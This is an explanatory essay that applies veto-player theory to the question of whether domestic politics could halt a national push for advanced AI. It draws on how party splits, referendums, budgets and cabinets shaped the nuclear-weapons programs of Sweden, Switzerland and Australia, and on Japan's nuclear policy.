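# Could domestic veto points halt a national push for advanced AI?

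## What is a veto point, and what would halting a national AI push mean?

A veto point is a stage in a political decision at which somebody can block it, such as a committee vote, a budget vote, a referendum or a permit. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some governments change policy easily and others hardly at all, mostly using examples like pensions, taxes and health insurance. It also applies to weapons. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia each explored getting nuclear weapons and then dropped the effort. Party splits, popular votes, budget fights and rivalry between military services all played some part.

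The kinds of obstacle that can stop a state bomb program might not stop a country's push for advanced AI. A bomb program belongs to the state and depends on public money, so ministers and legislators have to keep approving it. Private companies do most of the building in AI, funded by customers and investors, and there is no single program for a parliament to cancel. An obstacle that cuts off a state program's funding might leave a private industry alone, or even shield it from regulation. The United States is the main test, since many of the leading developers are there.

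### Who can block a decision

The standard theory comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo, meaning the policy now in force, can change. If the veto player is a body with many members, such as a chamber of parliament, a majority of them has to agree. The definition is about changes of policy. This matters a great deal for AI, because a veto player can keep a law from passing, but the definition gives it no power to stop an activity that needs no law.

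Tsebelis sorted veto players by where their power comes from. Institutional veto players get theirs from the constitution. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) gives the American President, House and Senate as examples. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, as in much of Western Europe. They have power because a coalition that overrides one of its parties may lose that party's support, and the government may then fall. A leader of Denmark's liberal party once said of such a coalition that the party could stop everything it did not like. Partisan veto power is weaker than the constitutional kind, though, because a party's own legislators may rebel against a coalition deal, and a minority government can often find votes elsewhere.

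Two rules also complicate the American list of three. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the President. A minority in the Senate can block bills, because ending a filibuster (a tactic for keeping a bill from a vote) takes three-fifths of the chamber (Louk and Gamage, 2015, *Preventing Government Shutdowns*).

Ellen Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) treats a policy decision as a series of steps in different arenas, from the cabinet to parliament to the voters, and examines where opponents can block it. Her cases were the attempts of Swedish, French and Swiss governments to introduce national health insurance and control what doctors earned. Doctors objected in all three countries. The Swedish doctors had the least success, although they seemed to have the most bargaining power. They were the scarcest, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959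 against 710 in Switzerland, and nearly all of them belonged to a single association. But Sweden's Social Democratic government had dependable majorities in both chambers, so once the cabinet had decided, the doctors had no later chance to block the decision. Swiss opponents could force a referendum, and in 1970 Switzerland still had no national health insurance.

Louk and Gamage, like many writers, use "veto player" and "veto point" interchangeably. It is more useful to distinguish the player, who can block a policy, from the point, where it can be blocked. A veto point has no effect unless opponents use it, as Immergut (2010) stresses in *Political Institutions*, and it matters only when the majority there differs from the government's. The Swiss case is awkward for anyone who hopes that veto points will restrain AI companies, because the state wanted change, the private profession wanted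 to be left alone, and the referendum helped the profession.

### A worked example

Tsebelis's main result is that adding a veto player, or moving the existing ones further apart, never makes change easier. A hypothetical example shows why. AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a halt). The status quo is 1, and three veto players want 2, 5 and 9. Each follows the simple rule in Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its own ideal.

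The player at 2 is one step from the status quo at 1, so it accepts only points less than one step from 2, between 1 and 3. The player at 5 is four steps from the status quo and accepts anything between 1 and 9. The player at 9 accepts everything above 1. Only points between 1 and 3 are acceptable to all three, so a modest tightening can pass but a halt cannot, even though the three ideals average more than 5.

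If the player at 2 moves to 1, it already has its favorite policy and will accept no other, so no change passes, however strongly the other two feel.

The players' positions matter more than their number. Removing the player at 5 from the original example leaves the range at 1 to 3, because anything that satisfies the players at 2 and 9 also satisfies the one at 5. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". But adding a player at 1.5 would cut the range to between 1 and 2. Where the players end up within the range depends on who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome should be just under 3 if the player at 9 makes the offer, and 2 if the player at 2 does.

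A halt could pass only if every veto player preferred it to the status quo. On a scale where 1 is the status quo and 10 is a halt, each player's ideal would have to lie above the midpoint, 5.5. A player at 5 wants far stricter limits than the present ones but would still choose the status quo over a halt.

Real politics is less tidy, because bargaining covers many issues at once. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that even a large number of veto players could easily agree on change if they cared about different issues and could trade. Ganghof's more troubling objection is that nobody can directly observe what a veto player wants. Researchers infer it from what the player did, which is the behavior they set out to explain, so a sufficiently flexible scholar can fit a veto explanation to almost any outcome. Ganghof's example is a study of British pension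 reform. When a powerful government made concessions, the study kept the theory intact by counting the executive as several players. A scholar explaining why a country gave up the bomb could easily do the same.

The theory also doesn't imply that blocking is good or bad. Many veto players preserve whatever is already there. Tsebelis expects them to produce high budget deficits in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low ones in a country used to low deficits, such as Switzerland. Their effect on AI therefore depends heavily on what they would be preserving.

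### If nobody decides

The example assumed that policy stays at 1 if the players fail to agree. This is an assumption about the default outcome, which is what happens to an activity if nobody makes a new decision about it. Tsebelis knew it was a simplification. In his 1995 article he called "default solution" the better general term. He conceded the point again in a footnote to his 2002 book, but kept "status quo", reasoning that the two are usually the same.

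When Congress fails to pass an ordinary bill, Louk and Gamage explain, the old law stays in force. If the Affordable Care Act had failed in 2010, the existing health laws would have carried on. Public money is different because an appropriation, a legislature's grant of money for a stated purpose and period, runs out. Federal law forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so most of the spending stops without a new budget. Laws with a built-in expiry date work in much the same way.

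If AI development depended on a permission that expired every year, the default outcome would be 10 instead of 1. The three players would be the same as before.

| Player's ideal | Accepts if the default is 1 | Accepts if the default is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | between 1 and 3 | anything below 10 |
| 5 | between 1 and 9 | above 0 and below 10 |
| 9 | anything above 1 | between 8 and 10 |
| All three together | between 1 and 3 | between 8 and 10 |

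The policies that can pass have moved from one end of the scale to the other, although no player has changed their mind. The player at 9 now has the strong bargaining position. If that player wanted 10, nothing would pass and development would stop.

That is why an annual grant is exposed in a way that a lawful private activity is not. A program that lives on yearly appropriations has to win a vote every year. A company training a model with its investors' money doesn't have to win one, and legislators who deadlock over AI leave it free to carry on. (Private work does need some fresh approvals, a building permit for instance, and there the default is on the objector's side again.)

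Even a lapse in funding rarely ends a program. Louk and Gamage describe government shutdowns as short-term crises that last until politicians strike a deal, and Wisconsin and Rhode Island have reduced the risk with rules that continue funding when a budget is late. A lapse would end a program only if someone kept refusing a deal after the consequences had become clear.

Inaction can also change what a policy does. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "drift" for what happens when rules stay fixed while circumstances change, and write that such inaction "does not preserve the status quo". For example, a minimum wage that isn't adjusted for inflation buys less every year, even though nobody voted to cut it. They report that drift is most likely where parties are polarized and veto points are numerous, as they are in the United States. Their cases come from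 labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, but drift seems likely in AI too, because a rule written for last year's models stays on the books while the models get stronger. Policy is then still at 1 on the scale, even though what companies do under it has changed a lot. Drift also creates opposition, because the people who lose by it organize and usually look for another arena where their opponents can't block them.

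### What a national push consists of

A national push for AI is a country's combined private and public effort, backed by its government, to build the most capable AI. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are usually called frontier AI. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did only one job. A model at the frontier now probably won't be there in a year or so.

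Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. This takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert assessment, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that. So developers run many thousands of chips together in data centers, which need land, a great deal of electricity and usually someone's permission.

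Models also use compute after training, every time they answer, and developers have lately made much of their progress by letting models calculate for longer before they answer. A rule that stopped only the largest training runs would still let developers improve models this way.

The government's role in the push is harder to identify. The government buys AI for its own agencies, pays for some research, helps get power lines and buildings approved, and can protect companies from stricter rules. Removing any one of these would weaken the push but probably wouldn't end it.

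### Halt, delay, relocation, new conditions

People who say that a vote or a lawsuit could "stop AI" may mean different things. In the strict sense, a halt is an end to the development of more capable AI in a country, though existing models can stay in use. It has to last, and it has to bind every developer, because if only one company withdraws, its customers and engineers are left to its rivals.

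A delay means the same work happens later. A budget standoff can hold up a grant for six weeks, or a lawsuit a building for a year. Delays sometimes become halts, when staff leave and investors lose patience, but a halt is a separate event that needs its own evidence. A delay can also be valuable in itself, for example to people who want more time for safety testing.

A county that imposes a moratorium on data centers, meaning a temporary legal ban on building them, may only cause the developer to relocate to the next county, which leaves the national push intact. If the developer goes abroad instead, the country's own push shrinks but the world's does not. That outcome satisfies objectors who were worried about noise and power bills, but it does little for those who feared the technology itself.

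With new conditions, the work goes ahead on changed terms, such as tests before release, reports to a regulator, or a higher price for electricity. These outcomes fall in the middle of the scale from 0 to 10. Delay and relocation aren't on the scale because they concern when and where the work happens.

A canceled data center is good evidence that somebody used a veto point. Before calling it part of a halt, we would want to know whether the developer built in another state or came back the next year with a revised plan, and whether a competitor took the chips.

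## How did domestic politics act on the Swedish, Swiss and Australian bomb programs?

The three programs had reached very different stages when they ended. Sweden had reactors designed with plutonium production in mind, and its scientists had worked on weapon designs. Switzerland had secret studies and several tons of uranium. Australia had a small research reactor. The chairman of its atomic energy commission wanted a much bigger reactor, and for three years the country had a prime minister who wanted the bomb.

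People refused particular things, such as a party's endorsement or a line in the budget, often because of concerns other than the bomb. No single refusal stopped the Swedish, Swiss or Australian program. Some had much less effect than they seem to have had in hindsight.

### A divided party in Sweden

The Swedish military began asking about the bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. According to Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, its leaders turned to a new defense research agency (FOA). From 1949 FOA shared the work with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company for civilian nuclear power. The company chose heavy-water reactors, which could run on Sweden's own natural uranium and also produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Sweden could therefore pay for them as an energy program and let its parliament, the Riksdag, decide about a bomb later. FOA's goal was 100 tactical weapons,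 mainly for use against an invading army.

Until 1954, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed Swedish nuclear weapons. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for them in a published report, and the parties then had to take positions. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favor, the Liberals leaned in favor without committing, and the Centre Party was undecided. The governing Social Democrats had prominent people on both sides. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to acquire the weapons. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, opposed them and later became the strongest voice against them.

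The federation had no formal power to block anything, but it could make a private disagreement public. When the party board first formally discussed the bomb, in February 1956, Thorsson announced that the federation would oppose it openly. Erlander had come to the meeting intending to propose a delay. He argued that the government still knew too little about how to produce the weapons, and that a Swedish decision would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both camps could gain from waiting, since opponents could keep campaigning while supporters made technical preparations. The board agreed to put off the decision until 1958, but Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

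Tsebelis's models give each party one ideal policy. Sweden's Social Democrats had two, so the party could neither approve the bomb nor reject it. As long as nobody decided, Sweden would by default have no bomb, because building one required the Riksdag's approval, but the research would continue, because it was already under way and funded.

By 1958 the scientists were confident that Sweden could build a bomb. The government put two research programs before the Riksdag. The "device" program was meant for use if Sweden decided to acquire nuclear weapons, and the "protection" program, which would study civil defense and other countries' arsenals, was meant for use if it decided against them. Erlander's government recommended the protection program while insisting that the decision on acquiring weapons was still to come. In July the Riksdag approved more money for FOA on those terms, so Sweden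 adopted the protection program without deciding against nuclear weapons. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that it was too early to decide. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons, but they did not press for a final vote either.

What FOA then did with the money is disputed. The 1958 bill ruled out research aimed directly at producing weapons, although the government admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line between protecting against a bomb and designing one. In 1960 the Riksdag widened the definition of permitted research, because FOA and several politicians thought the first one too narrow to keep open the option of building a bomb. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), a study of FOA's declassified files for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the agency had overstepped the limits at least a couple of times by working out what a bomb would require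 and how much it would cost. It also concluded that the government had introduced the word "protection" to escape criticism. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped to get the files declassified, disputed Jonter's analysis of the protection research, and some documents were still secret. The finding about FOA's actions seems firmer than the one about ministers' motives. Jonter's later article describes protection research as, for practical purposes, a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if policy changed.

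The party split therefore delayed a decision to build the bomb, but not much of the work. Erlander kept putting the decision off. In December 1958 he set up and chaired a party committee with members from both camps. A year later it advised that the Riksdag could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide.

The opponents used the time to organize. In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. It barred communists from speaking for it, so that nobody could use them to discredit it. Labor unions, churches and temperance societies came out against the bomb, and Swedish newspapers and magazines ran nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69% and the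 share who were unsure fell from 24% to 14%.

Public opinion could not formally block the program, but by the time the postponements ended, approving a bomb would have been far more politically damaging to any government than in 1956. Erlander had also changed his mind. He began to have doubts around 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. In August 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Sweden still had no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, no secure supply of heavy water and no aircraft ready to carry a bomb.

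### Two lost votes in Switzerland

Swiss opponents of the bomb, unlike Swedish ones, could force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. An amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's states. The opponents forced two such votes and lost both.

The Swiss government had been interested in the bomb since 1945. Under confidential guidelines from February 1946, quoted in the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*, a study commission was to strive for a Swiss weapon. Yet the responsible minister assured Parliament that year that Switzerland was not planning nuclear armament. In May 1958 opponents founded a national movement against nuclear armament and decided to launch an initiative. Two months later the Federal Council, the seven-member cabinet, said publicly that the army needed the most effective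 weapons available, including nuclear ones. Many people took this as a decision to get the bomb, but in August the Federal Council explained that it had only decided to keep studying the question, according to Bolliger (2010), *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*.

The movement began collecting signatures in October. Its initiative would have banned the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons on Swiss soil, which would have made the program unconstitutional. Voters rejected it on April 1, 1962, by 537,138 to 286,895. Three French-speaking cantons (Neuchâtel, Vaud and Geneva) and Italian-speaking Ticino voted yes, Neuchâtel by more than 70%. Every German-speaking canton voted no, and in parts of central Switzerland the yes vote was well under 20%.

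Switzerland's Social Democrats were as divided as Sweden's, but in Switzerland the division helped the bomb's supporters. Swiss opponents needed to win a vote, whereas in Sweden a divided party was enough to prevent a decision. Prominent Swiss Social Democrats joined the peace movement in the spring of 1958, while the party's right wing publicly opposed the planned ban. At a special congress in Lucerne that October, the party tried to stay together by agreeing to reject the ban and launch its own milder initiative, which would require a popular vote before the army could acquire nuclear weapons. In 1962 the national party accordingly recommended voting against the ban, but its branches in Ticino and the mainly French-speaking cantons recommended voting for it.

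The Social Democrats' own initiative came to a vote on May 26, 1963. It would have created a new veto point, with the electorate as the veto player. The government told Parliament that it would be irresponsible to expose such a question to "the passionate atmosphere of a public referendum". The government's supporters argued that voters could not be well informed without giving away military secrets, and that they could not decide fast enough. The Social Democrats replied that consulting the people on secondary matters but not on this one made a mockery of democracy. *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (Bolliger 2010) describes their campaign in German-speaking Switzerland as rather listless, without even a printed poster. They had hoped to withdraw the initiative in exchange for a weaker right, a vote held only on demand, but the center-right parties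 would not give them enough support. Voters rejected the initiative by 451,238 to 274,061. Compared with the vote the year before, the yes share rose from 34.8% to 37.8%, but turnout was lower and fewer people voted yes.

The referendums did not stop the Swiss program, which if anything sped up. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, a government historian's account based on internal files, calls the 1962 result a stimulating signal and dates a phase of intensive work from it. In November 1963 the planners finished a 58-page report on how Switzerland could make its own weapons. They put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years using uranium, or 2,100 million over 27 years using plutonium. By April 1964 they were considering test explosions in underground caverns, at a site where the army could seal off everything within two or three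 kilometers. The Cuban missile crisis also fell between the two votes, so the referendums were probably not the only cause of this activity.

The referendum was much weaker here than in Immergut's health insurance case because opponents of the bomb had to use it to pass a new law, while opponents of health insurance used it to block one. When the bomb's opponents failed, the government was as free to study nuclear weapons as before. A Swiss citizen who wanted to keep the question open, without wanting a bomb, had good reason to vote no in 1962.

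### An aircraft bill and the Swiss bomb

Financial pressure held back the Swiss bomb program where the votes had not. In April 1961 the Federal Council asked Parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage III S fighters. The bomb planners were also interested in this aircraft. Etienne Primault, who commanded the air force, had mused in 1957 about a plane like the Mirage flying to Moscow with atomic bombs on board, and in May 1964 the planners set their first requirement at 50 bombs for Mirages to drop.

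On April 24, 1964, the Federal Council went back to Parliament for another 576 million francs, about two-thirds of the original price. (The summary at the end of Stussi-Lauterburg's account gives 567 million, apparently a slip.) The same day, with very bad timing, the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, requested 20 million francs over three years for the next stage of work on the bomb. He wanted to look for uranium in Switzerland, settle the question of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and clarify how to design and test a weapon.

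The extra cost of the Mirages led to the first parliamentary inquiry in the history of the modern Swiss state. It reported on September 1 that Parliament had approved the purchase on misleading information. Switzerland cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57, and both Annasohn and Primault left their posts. The Federal Council had dealt with the application for bomb money on June 5, before the inquiry reported. It told the departments concerned to spend about three years assembling the documents needed for a decision, and it allowed the military department only one expert for this work.

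Parliament never voted on the 20 million francs because the Federal Council refused its own military department's request, probably with Parliament in mind. When the Council ordered the first serious studies in December 1958, it accepted the finance department's view that credits for the purpose must appear separately in the budget. The planners would therefore have had to ask openly for nuclear weapons money from legislators who had just found the military more than half a billion francs over budget.

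Stussi-Lauterburg considers the Mirage affair the turning point. His case rests mostly on timing and on the collapse of trust between Parliament, the Federal Council and the military. It is plausible, but the program's political backers were already lukewarm before the affair. The Federal Council had never been very eager, and in 1960 it flatly rejected Annasohn's proposal to ask the Americans, British and Soviets for offers to sell Switzerland nuclear weapons. Stussi-Lauterburg also gives no sign that the legislators, who were angry about aircraft, were trying to stop the bomb program.

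The Swiss program continued after the refusal of 1964. In 1967 the planners asked for a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff within five years, but the new head of the military department, Nello Celio, allowed them only two or three people. In 1968 the planners calculated that 400 warheads would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year. Celio then moved to the finance department, which in 1969 refused to budget the 1.5 million francs requested for centrifuge development. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that November and ratified it in 1977.

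A working committee carried on anyway, to preserve Switzerland's ability to build a bomb if the treaty collapsed. From 1970 to 1972 it cost less than 68,000 francs, including two physicists' salaries. The cuts had left a program too small to build anything and so cheap that nobody hurried to close it. The chief of armament, whose job existed because of the Mirage affair, was one of the officials who steered the committee's discussions away from weapon design. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years, and in 1988 its members asked the government to dissolve it.

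### Rival services and a tight budget in Sweden

In the 1950s, Swedish officers strongly agreed that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. That agreement broke up in the early 1960s, partly because American strategy was changing and many officers came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. The other reason was money. The air force would have carried the bombs and could expect most of the accompanying funds, so the navy and the army feared losing out in later budgets. (Jonter's article has "the armed forces and the navy", but in context "the armed forces" must mean the army.) The air force also had doubts, because it was developing an expensive new fighter and a bomb program might mean fewer of those aircraft or none.

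The services could make it much easier for politicians to leave the matter alone by no longer demanding the bomb, though no service chief had a veto over it. Swedlund had asked for nuclear weapons in 1954, but in a 1965 report his successor called the bomb a political question and asked only for money to continue research.

In May 1966 Sweden's supreme commander, Torsten Rapp, asked for a limited sum to shorten the time the country would need to build a bomb from about seven years to four. The government passed his request to a defense commission in which the four non-communist parties sat, and the commission did not act on it. *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney, 1967), an intelligence memorandum for the US State Department, describes the episode. The research money had to be appropriated, so the request could fail without anyone voting against it.

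In January 1967 the Social Democrats went further and proposed a defense budget about 545 million kronor below what Rapp had asked for, which would bring military spending under 4% of national income for the first time in over ten years. The new Viggen fighter was already taking so much of the money that Rapp warned he might have to halve the number of air squadrons. The head of the air force called the budget catastrophic. The parties behind the cut told Rapp to study how the forces could manage on less, and specifically excluded nuclear weapons from the study.

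The minority government needed other parties' votes. The Conservatives walked out of the defense commission in protest, but this gave them no leverage because the Liberals and the Centre Party largely accepted the cut. The Conservatives were therefore not a veto player in Tsebelis's terms.

The cut had little to do with the bomb. Inflation was high, and the Social Democrats feared losing power in 1968 after doing badly in the 1966 local elections. Denney judged that the cut made a Swedish bomb even less likely, but was not sure it would reduce nuclear research at all. By then, public support for the bomb had collapsed, the prime minister had turned against the weapons, and Rapp himself was trying only to keep the option open. The budget fight closed off one of the last ways of reviving the bomb program, but it can't explain why Sweden had gone a decade without deciding to build a bomb.

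### Cabinets and prime ministers in Australia

Australia's air force first proposed getting the bomb in 1956, and by early 1958 all three chiefs of staff agreed that the country should seek nuclear weapons. The obstacle was the prime minister, Robert Menzies. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh, 1997), which draws on declassified papers, reports that the head of the air force, Frederick Scherger, asked his British counterpart about buying bombs in 1957, most likely without Menzies's knowledge. Menzies raised the subject half-heartedly with the British prime minister and expressed doubts about it himself. When the officers kept up their private contacts, he had his defense minister forbid them, in April 1958, to discuss the matter with the British without permission.

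The order settled only who could ask about nuclear weapons, and in August Menzies himself asked a visiting British minister about warheads. Historians disagree about what he wanted. Walsh writes of attempts to obtain weapons under purely Australian control. In *Isotopes and Identity*, Hymans (2000) finds no evidence that Menzies or his cabinet wanted an independent deterrent, and thinks they wanted a firm promise of British weapons in an emergency. Whatever Menzies wanted, the cabinet repeatedly rejected the more ambitious proposals. It refused a proposal for tactical weapons in 1959 and, after Menzies had retired, a power reactor in 1966. Philip Baxter, who chaired the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, also failed in the 1950s to win support for a plant to make weapons-grade plutonium.

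This changed when John Gorton became prime minister at the start of 1968. He had argued for an Australian nuclear weapon as a senator in 1957. The ministers for supply, defense and national development now supported him, as did Baxter's commission. The Department of External Affairs and the Treasury were opposed, the Treasury mainly because of the cost. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee, 2013), a volume of official documents, cites a warning from the head of the Treasury that manufacturing the weapons would be only the beginning.

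The first fight was over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and deadlock helped the bomb's supporters. For nearly two years the cabinet was too divided to act, which left Australia free to build a weapon. In February 1970 Gorton gave way and agreed to sign. He had earlier told the British high commissioner that it would be stupid to sign a treaty without meaning to ratify it, but he more or less did that. Countries that signed before the treaty came into force were not bound until they ratified it, and Gorton said openly that signing did not mean Australia had decided to ratify.

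The second fight was over a 500-megawatt nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales, which Gorton announced during the 1969 election campaign. Its official purpose was to generate electricity, but the minister who recommended it noted that it would produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, available for advanced reactors "or other special purposes". Officials had also calculated that a program based on a power reactor and making enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars. Gorton admitted in 1999 that the reactor was attractive partly because it could be used to make an atomic bomb if Australia later decided it wanted one.

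Gorton and Baxter knew that most of the government did not want a bomb, so they argued for the reactor on economic grounds. The commission's staff therefore judged the bids on cost and engineering, as they would for any power station. Baxter favored the Canadian design because it was the best suited to making plutonium, but he could not tell them that. A fellow commissioner, Maurice Timbs, attacked his reasoning in a confidential memo in 1970. The staff recommended a British reactor, and Baxter gave in. One of them, Keith Alder, said later that "no one in their right mind" would try to make plutonium in it. Because Gorton and Baxter had disguised the project's purpose, the staff were able to remove most of its military value before the cabinet made a final decision.

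The economic case was also poor. Cabinet papers reported by The Age, a Melbourne newspaper, put the price at $131.3 million. William McMahon, then treasurer, warned that the national government stood to lose about $100 million. The states were responsible for electricity, and the cabinet's approval depended on the agreement of New South Wales. Ministers later worried that they would seem to be taking over that role.

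In March 1971 Gorton's party replaced him with McMahon. Gorton had become unpopular with voters and legislators for many reasons, and the Jervis Bay reactor does not seem to have been an important one. But the project now needed the approval of McMahon, who had warned about its cost and lobbied within the government for the treaty. He put it off.

Walsh and Hymans both attribute this to the cost and the treaty. *Record by Cumes of Conversation with Timbs* (Cumes, 1971), a diplomat's note of a lunch that July, gives another reason. Timbs told Cumes that Baxter had rigged the tender in favor of the British, and that the government had deferred the reactor for 12 months because Timbs exposed this to the minister. Timbs was not a neutral source, since he was feuding with Baxter and spent part of the lunch discussing who should replace him. But his account is compatible with the other explanations.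 An irregular tender would be a good reason to wait a year, and the cost and the treaty would explain why McMahon did not revive the plan afterward.

The reactor had only been deferred, and Baxter also wanted an enrichment plant, which would make uranium concentrated enough for bombs. France was willing to help, and Australian technicians visited the French military enrichment plant three times between July 1971 and February 1972. Baxter's handwritten notes include estimates of how many bombs such a plant could supply. McMahon was more open to the enrichment plant than to the reactor because enriched uranium looked profitable.

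The Labor Party won the December 1972 election under Gough Whitlam. His government ratified the treaty in January 1973, as Labor had promised in opposition. It also canceled Jervis Bay for good and removed Baxter from his advisory posts. The French enrichment project collapsed in a dispute over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Whitlam was not against the technology, and his government kept funding enrichment research and announced cooperation on it with Japan in 1974.

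Ratification lasted because it made not having the bomb the default. Until 1973 a later cabinet could have revived the bomb by approving a reactor or a plant. Afterward it would have had to publicly withdraw from a treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the conservative parties returned to power under Malcolm Fraser in 1975. Some of their leaders had spoken of keeping a nuclear option, but Fraser's government did not reopen the question.

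The table sets out the main refusals in all three countries.

| Lever | Country | Act refused | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party split | Sweden, 1956–1960s | Social Democrats would not agree to acquire the bomb | Delay of about a decade; design work went on as "protection" research |
| Party split | Switzerland, 1958–1962 | The national Social Democratic party would not back a ban | Weaker campaign against the bomb |
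| Popular vote | Switzerland, April 1962 | Voters rejected a constitutional ban | Program continued and intensified |
| Popular vote | Switzerland, May 1963 | Voters rejected a compulsory vote before acquisition | No new veto point; program continued |
| Parliamentary budget | Switzerland, 1964 | Parliament balked at the Mirage overrun; the Federal Council refused 20 million francs for bomb work | 57 aircraft instead of 100; bomb studies cut to one expert, but not ended until 1988 |
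| Parliamentary budget | Sweden, 1966–1967 | The defense commission did not act on a request for research money | Preparation time stayed at about seven years |
| Military rivalry | Sweden, 1960s | The services stopped pressing for the bomb | Less pressure on politicians to decide |
| Cabinet | Australia, 1958–1966 | Menzies barred military approaches to Britain; cabinets refused tactical weapons and a power reactor | No weapons program began |
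| Change of leader | Australia, 1971 | McMahon would not go ahead with Jervis Bay | Delay; enrichment talks with France continued |
| Change of government | Australia, 1973 | Whitlam canceled Jervis Bay and gave up the nuclear option by treaty | End of the bomb effort |

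## How much did veto points matter beside other causes?

People in Sweden, Switzerland and Australia refused to support steps toward nuclear weapons, and all three countries gave up pursuing them, but that doesn't show that the refusals were the reason. In the same years, the United States was pressing Sweden not to build nuclear weapons, Swedish cost estimates were rising, and politicians were wondering whether a few bombs would protect a small neutral state or make it a target. Some other democracies also had political parties and budget fights, yet they built nuclear weapons.

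### Six veto players in Japan

The fullest argument for domestic vetoes rests on Japan, which has long had the technology for a bomb and has not built one. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), Hymans argues that, other things being equal, a country is less likely to seek nuclear weapons the more veto players have to agree. Somebody powerful always has to want the bomb, but where many established players have a say, they all have to want it at once, which rarely happens. Hymans counts only the veto players in nuclear policy, including ministries and private companies.

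Japan's nuclear program began with a plan for only one veto point. In 1954, Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative politician, used his party's swing vote to win the first large nuclear budget. In Hymans's reading, he wanted a program under the prime minister's control that a later prime minister could quickly turn to weapons.

The plan soon failed. The first chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, a newspaper owner named Matsutaro Shoriki, brought in private industry as a full partner. The prime minister gradually lost control of the commission because factions in the ruling party bargained over who would run it. In 1968 the electrical utilities won the right to own the plutonium in their used fuel. The trade ministry took over the licensing of power plants in 1978, and by the mid-1990s the governors of Japan's prefectures were refusing new ones. Later the companies that build reactors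 fell out with the utilities and gained influence of their own. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Policy Gridlock in Japan*, in which Hymans summarizes his argument for policymakers, finds that the number of veto players rose from three in the 1960s to six in the 2000s.

The effect of veto points is easiest to see in Japan's plutonium stockpile. At the end of 2009 Japan had about 35 tons of plutonium separated from used fuel, which foreign analysts often cited as proof that it could arm itself quickly. But about 24 tons were in Britain and France and belonged to the utilities. Only about 2 tons were both inside Japan and owned by the state, and the agency that held them had three utility representatives on its nine-member board. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would have had to take the material from private companies or persuade a mixed board to give it up.

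This makes a sudden Japanese bomb very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that veto players are the reason Japan has no bomb. Hymans does report one clear refusal. Hiromi Arisawa, who sat on the commission for seventeen years, told a newspaper in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed him to allow basic research on making an atomic bomb, and that he had always said no. Otherwise the argument depends mostly on the absence of attempts. Nakasone, a strong prime minister from 1982 to 1987, still favored a nuclear option but left the policy alone. Hymans concludes that the institutions left him unable to change it. Public hostility to nuclear weapons or the American alliance would explain his inaction about as well. Ganghof's warning about inferring players' wishes from their behavior applies here.

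Counting veto players may also exaggerate their effect. In Tsebelis's model, a player whose position lies between the others' adds no further obstacle. Japan's reactor builders wanted much the same energy policy as the trade ministry, so the sixth veto player probably made less difference than the third.

### Why Japan kept its reactors

Nuclear power provided a cleaner test in 2011. In March an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Dai-Ichi plant. On July 14 Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for Japan to give up nuclear energy, with wide public support. The other veto players blocked the proposal within hours, and Kan had to explain that he had only given a personal opinion. His successor backed away from the proposal.

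The same players who made it harder to build a bomb therefore also made it harder to close the reactors. Hymans's theory predicts this, since having many veto players makes any large change difficult, in either direction. He calls the gridlock a "mixed blessing".

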